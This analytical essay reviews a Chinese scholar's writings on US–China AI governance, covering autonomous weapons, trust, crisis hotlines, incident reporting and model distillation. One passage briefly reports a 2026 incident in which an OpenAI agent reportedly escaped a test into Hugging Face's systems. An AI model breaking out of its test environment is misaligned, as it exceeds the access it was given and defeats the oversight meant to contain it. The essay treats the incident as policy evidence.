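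The article is mostly about military AI. The experts considered rules for AI-enabled weapons, especially autonomous ones, the most important problem. They had agreed on 25 terms but still differed on how to tell autonomy from intelligence. This matters because a treaty limiting autonomous weapons has to define when a weapon becomes autonomous. Xiao and Zhu suggested creating a scale of autonomy and placing known weapons on it using public information. They expected governments to find civilian AI easier to discuss than weapons, so they wanted Track II talks on military AI to continue.

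By 2026 autonomous weapons had become a minor theme in her articles. She now writes mainly about criminals and terrorists using AI for cyberattacks, models that make biological weapons easier to produce, AI agents that behave unexpectedly, and accidents that a rival mistakes for attacks. The CISS–Brookings dialogue made a similar shift, and AI agents have become far more capable.

One of her examples is a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped from a test into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it, and Xiao took this as evidence that international cooperation is needed. This is fairly weak evidence, because anyone can download an open model without talking to its developers.

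### How much trust do the two sides need?

In April 2025 Xiao thought that trust had to come first. *Can U.S. and China Rebuild Trust on AI?* (Xiao, 2025) divides trust into credibility, predictability and reliability. She argued that mutual suspicion had destroyed credibility, that the early foreign policy of Trump's second term had made predictability scarce, and that AI systems themselves were unreliable. She concluded that rebuilding a basic level of trust was "the only way out".

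In March 2026, Xiao took a different view, arguing in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (Xiao 2026) that the two countries disagree about the role of trust. Western security policy tends to treat trust as something that rules and transparency can gradually produce. Chinese diplomacy more often treats it as a precondition for cooperation, so formally cooperating with a distrusted country on a sensitive technology looks riskier than doing nothing. She thought AI was weakening this reasoning, because a system that gets out of control can do damage across borders whether or not the governments trust each other.

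She called strategic trust over AI unrealistic and proposed limited cooperation that didn't depend on it, to make miscalculation less likely. The US and China could exchange information about accidents, agree on minimum safety principles for high-risk uses, discuss misuse at a technical level and maintain a channel for communicating in a crisis.

This is probably her most useful idea, because it explains how talks can stall when both sides are sincere. The Americans propose a mechanism to build trust, and the Chinese wonder why they should accept one from someone they don't trust. But she gives no examples or sources for the contrast, and it is too simple. American officials also refuse to share sensitive technology with governments they distrust, as the export controls on chips show.

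She has not fully settled on the March position either. In *Beyond the AI Race*, from May 2026, she called trust essential for stability and presented small practical steps as a way to rebuild it, which is close to the view she had described as Western. The articles are compatible if she means that cooperation needs only a little trust to start and can then produce more. A sceptic would say that even that much trust is missing, and Xiao herself wrote in March that each government first asks whether a proposal helps the other side. Her answer is to start with subjects that are not very politically sensitive.

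In the May essay, Xiao also criticized the idea of an "AI race", arguing that it hides how much the two countries' AI industries depend on shared research and supply chains, rewards speed over safety, and makes even defensive steps look aggressive. But Xiao (2026) acknowledged in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that AI has major military and economic implications and that no major power wants to fall behind. Both governments would therefore still have a reason to compete if they stopped calling it a race.

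### An agenda for the official talks

Xiao's most detailed proposals are in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), a *Foreign Policy* essay of 31 August 2026. She took three categories of risk from the International AI Safety Report, a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and suggested measures for each.

| Risk | Proposed measures | Her view of the prospects |
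|---|---|---|
| Misuse by non-state actors | Steps to reduce AI-enabled cyber incidents; agreed categories of protected infrastructure; voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities; compatible watermarks for AI-made content; joint work against deepfakes, disinformation and fraud | The clearest opportunity for early cooperation |
| Malfunction of advanced systems | Closer methods for evaluating models, testing them before release, classifying risks and reporting incidents; responsible release practices; a joint technical working group that meets regularly | Some room for agreement despite competition |
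| Systemic risks | Cooperation on protecting children, and on AI's effects on jobs, retraining and education | Possibly the least sensitive politically |

The first category is narrower than in Bengio's report and Xiao's own 2025 summaries, which cover malicious use in general. In the Chinese translation on the CISS website, the category is simply the misuse of AI technology. The narrower English wording is diplomatic because it accuses neither government. But states also use AI for hacking, and a negative list would not achieve much unless it covered the governments' own hackers.

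Non-state actors were already an American priority. After the May summit, Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to them, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Chinese companies publish some of the strongest open-weight models, which anyone, including criminals, can download. Xiao lists "responsible release practices" as a subject for talks, but does not say whether they should ever prevent a company from publishing a model's weights.

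Xiao thinks the main obstacles are political. She asked both governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before talks, and to stop presenting every AI advance as a move in their rivalry. She also argues that scientists need places to meet, online or in third countries, without fearing that attending will make future travel harder or cause trouble for their employers. The request about sanctions would constrain Washington more than Beijing, since most of the restrictions she describes are American.

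### Contact points and unanswered calls

In the essay, Xiao's most urgent proposal is that the two governments be able to tell each other about serious incidents, unexpected behaviour by advanced models, failures affecting critical infrastructure and newly discovered vulnerabilities. This is meant to keep a technical fault from becoming a security crisis. If an AI system issues a false warning or carries out a cyber operation that nobody ordered, the other country could see a hostile act and retaliate, with little time or information to find out whether anyone meant it.

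She also identified an "expertise-authority gap". Much of the best knowledge about advanced AI is in companies, universities and specialist safety groups, while only governments can make policy or manage a national crisis. An official told that a model is malfunctioning may not know what to ask, and the engineers who would know have no authority to speak for the state. Xiao wants regular channels between experts and officials within each country. Between the two countries, she would start with designated emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which she does not name, and later build them into a fuller crisis mechanism.

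Her colleague Sun Chenghao takes a similar view. After the United States proposed at the trade talks of 20 September 2026 that the two countries set up a system to notify each other of AI safety problems, he called it technically feasible and said the governments should first define what to report and who should contact whom, according to 凤凰网's *美方在中美经贸磋商提出AI安全通报机制 中方学者称技术可行但需对等原则* (2026).

The strongest objection is that the Chinese side may not answer a hotline. In *Seatbelts for Speeders*, Freeman and McFarland (2026) showed that the 2023 spy balloon incident fits a long pattern. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Jiang Zemin refused to take President Clinton's call for several days. After a Chinese fighter and a US Navy aircraft collided in 2001, the foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador. Freeman and McFarland attribute this partly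 to slow bureaucracy, but they also argue that Chinese leaders think hotlines encourage American risk-taking near China, much as a seatbelt might encourage a speeding driver, and that some Chinese strategists see a crisis as a chance to gain leverage.

This also weakens the precedent Xiao cited in May, the hotlines between Washington and Moscow. Freeman and McFarland think American officials may expect too much of Beijing because the Soviet hotline worked.

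In November 2025 Xiao wrote that both sides must keep official channels open even in a crisis, but she did not explain how to ensure that the other side answers. Her account of trust makes the problem look worse, because if Chinese officials regard trust as a precondition for cooperation, they will be least willing to talk when a crisis has just destroyed it. In 2023 China's defence ministry said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

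Her modest starting point helps a little. Agencies could use their contact points for routine notices to give officials some practice before a serious incident. Freeman and McFarland also discuss a text-based line on which a junior official could acknowledge a message without having to reply to it. They describe one success, in the autumn of 2020, when China feared an American attack before the US election and General Mark Milley used the defence link to reassure his counterpart. Beijing may well answer when it is the side that wants an explanation. Getting an answer is harder after an accident involving a Chinese system, when Washington needs one within minutes and Chinese leaders have not yet decided what to say.

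### Military AI

CISS posted Xiao's main text on military AI, a reply to Melanie Sisson of Brookings, on 18 November 2025. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* describes how a crisis could develop from a technical failure or a government's use of AI, through its effects, to the other side's response. The United States and China cannot regulate every possible cause at once, so Sisson offered three ways to rank them. The two countries could multiply the probability of each event by its seriousness, though there is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities. They could count the scenarios in which a type of system might cause a crisis. Or they could begin with the systems closest to military use.

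Xiao (2025) praised this work but did not choose between the methods. She thought US–China competition over AI was a "security dilemma", a concept that the American political scientist John Herz introduced in 1950. In a security dilemma, a state that feels unsafe takes steps to protect itself, its rival sees those steps as a threat and does the same, and both end up less secure. Much of the argument came from her April 2025 article, including the conclusion that rebuilding basic trust was the only viable way forward. She still held that view four months before the March 2026 essay.

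She recommended that each country set "red lines" for national security, meaning sensitive areas where the two would not cooperate, and she wanted both to stop expanding these areas. They could then exchange safety principles and best practices on everything else. Sun used "red lines" differently in his reply to Sisson, to mean military uses of AI that all major powers would ban.

Colin Kahl, also replying to Sisson, raised a problem that Xiao did not address. An observer cannot easily tell a drone that uses AI from one that doesn't, and the same software may run on military and civilian networks. Inspectors would need such deep access that each side would fear spying. If uncertainty about each other's intentions drives the security dilemma, as Xiao says, this is a serious gap, because neither country could check the other's promises. Kahl suggested steps that depend less on inspection and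 are more specific than Xiao's, such as announcing exercises that involve drone swarms and pledging not to use AI against each other's nuclear command systems.

Her account of the dilemma is also uneven. She described American export controls, investment screening and alliances in some detail, but not China's military AI, even though each side's precautions alarm the other in such a dilemma.

### Distillation and securitisation

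Distillation means training a model on the answers that another, usually larger, model gives to a great many questions, so that it approximates the larger model's performance. In the spring of 2026, American AI companies and politicians accused Chinese companies of distilling US models without permission.

In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, published in the *South China Morning Post* on 23 April, Xiao treated the dispute as an example of securitisation, or treating a matter chiefly as a question of national security. She argued that Washington had come to see a common technique with an unclear legal status as a security threat, partly because China was catching up. She also argued that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were becoming gatekeepers that could decide, in the name of security, who gets advanced AI and on what terms. This would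 raise barriers to entry for their rivals and leave developing countries with two poor options: join an ecosystem run by a few foreign companies and accept its rules, or spend a lot of money and time building their own.

On 24 April the State Department told its diplomats to warn foreign governments about widespread efforts by Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to steal intellectual property from American labs, according to a Reuters story that introduces a reprint of Xiao's article. The complaint has some merit even for people who care little about intellectual property. A lab pays for research, data and computing power, and a competitor that trains on its model's answers gets part of the benefit while paying only for the queries. This makes export controls on chips less effective. The copy may also lack the original's safeguards, which matters for the cyber and biological risks that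 Xiao herself worries about.

She replied that the law is ambiguous and that American companies have used similar methods on one another. That may be true, but it does not answer the accusation against particular Chinese companies, and she avoided saying whether the accusation was well founded. She argued more persuasively that if American labs prevent copying by restricting access to their best models, they will also shut out start-ups and universities that have copied nothing. She did not say what a lab should be allowed to do instead.

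In August 2026 she returned to the power of these companies in *美国AI治理缘何陷入分歧* ("Why AI governance in the United States has become so divided"), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*. She asked who had authorised private companies to decide which risks are acceptable. She accepted that they should contribute their expertise, but wanted independent audits, outside supervision and clearer public explanations of major safety decisions. These demands are reasonable, and many American critics of the industry would agree with them. They apply equally to Chinese developers, whom the article does not mention.

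In her April article, Xiao described the companies partly as instruments of US government policy, while in August she described them as businesses that might become more powerful than states. In September 2025 she linked the US AI Action Plan to a "tech right" that favours innovation without prior permission. These views can be reconciled if Washington regulates its companies lightly at home while relying on them to keep advanced AI from China, but she has not brought them together in a single argument.

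### Help for developing countries

Xiao has supported AI training and other help for developing countries since at least July 2024, when she discussed a Chinese-sponsored UN resolution on the subject in a podcast. In 2025 she proposed that China and the United States provide this help together. Each had sponsored a UN resolution on AI the year before, and she wanted them to build on those resolutions under the UN and consider a new international body with authority over AI.

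By August 2026 she was presenting it more as a Chinese achievement. In *Beyond the AI race* (2026), which CISS reprinted from the state-owned English-language newspaper China Daily, she contrasted treating AI as a strategic asset and restricting access to it with treating it as a public good. As evidence that China was committed to the second approach, she cited the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai and a promise of 5,000 training places for developing countries.

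The contrast between a strategic asset and a public good is too simple, and Xiao's own argument about American companies is a good objection to it. If a country that relies on American AI has to accept the rules that come with it, a country that relies on Chinese AI may have to do the same. China also has commercial interests here. In February 2025, Xiao told China Daily that some Chinese companies had lost business opportunities in Southeast Asia after Washington put them on its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. None of this makes the training less useful to the people who receive it.

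### Where she agrees with Beijing

Xiao's views on development and the UN are close to China's official position. She says the Chinese delegation at the 2024 talks in Geneva stressed AI development, objected to US trade restrictions and wanted the UN to take the lead, while the Americans focused on safety risks. Her criticism of securitisation also matches Beijing's view, reported by AsiaOne, that safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers.

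The *Foreign Policy* essay is more independent. Its agenda consists almost entirely of risks, which the Americans had emphasized in Geneva. It mentions neither the UN nor help for developing countries, though she had stressed both in *China Daily* three weeks earlier. She says export controls can spoil the atmosphere for talks, but does not ask the governments to negotiate over them. Some of this may reflect what she thought American readers would find useful.

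She also criticised Beijing directly. She wrote that China had called for technical discussions free of politics but had not publicly set out a clear agenda or specific goals for the new dialogue. This left the United States to shape much of the international discussion and many of the proposed topics. China's official announcement in May supports her criticism, since it gave no details of what the talks would cover, as aisafetychina noted. CISS kept the criticism in its Chinese translation but wrote that the United States shapes the discussion only "to some extent".
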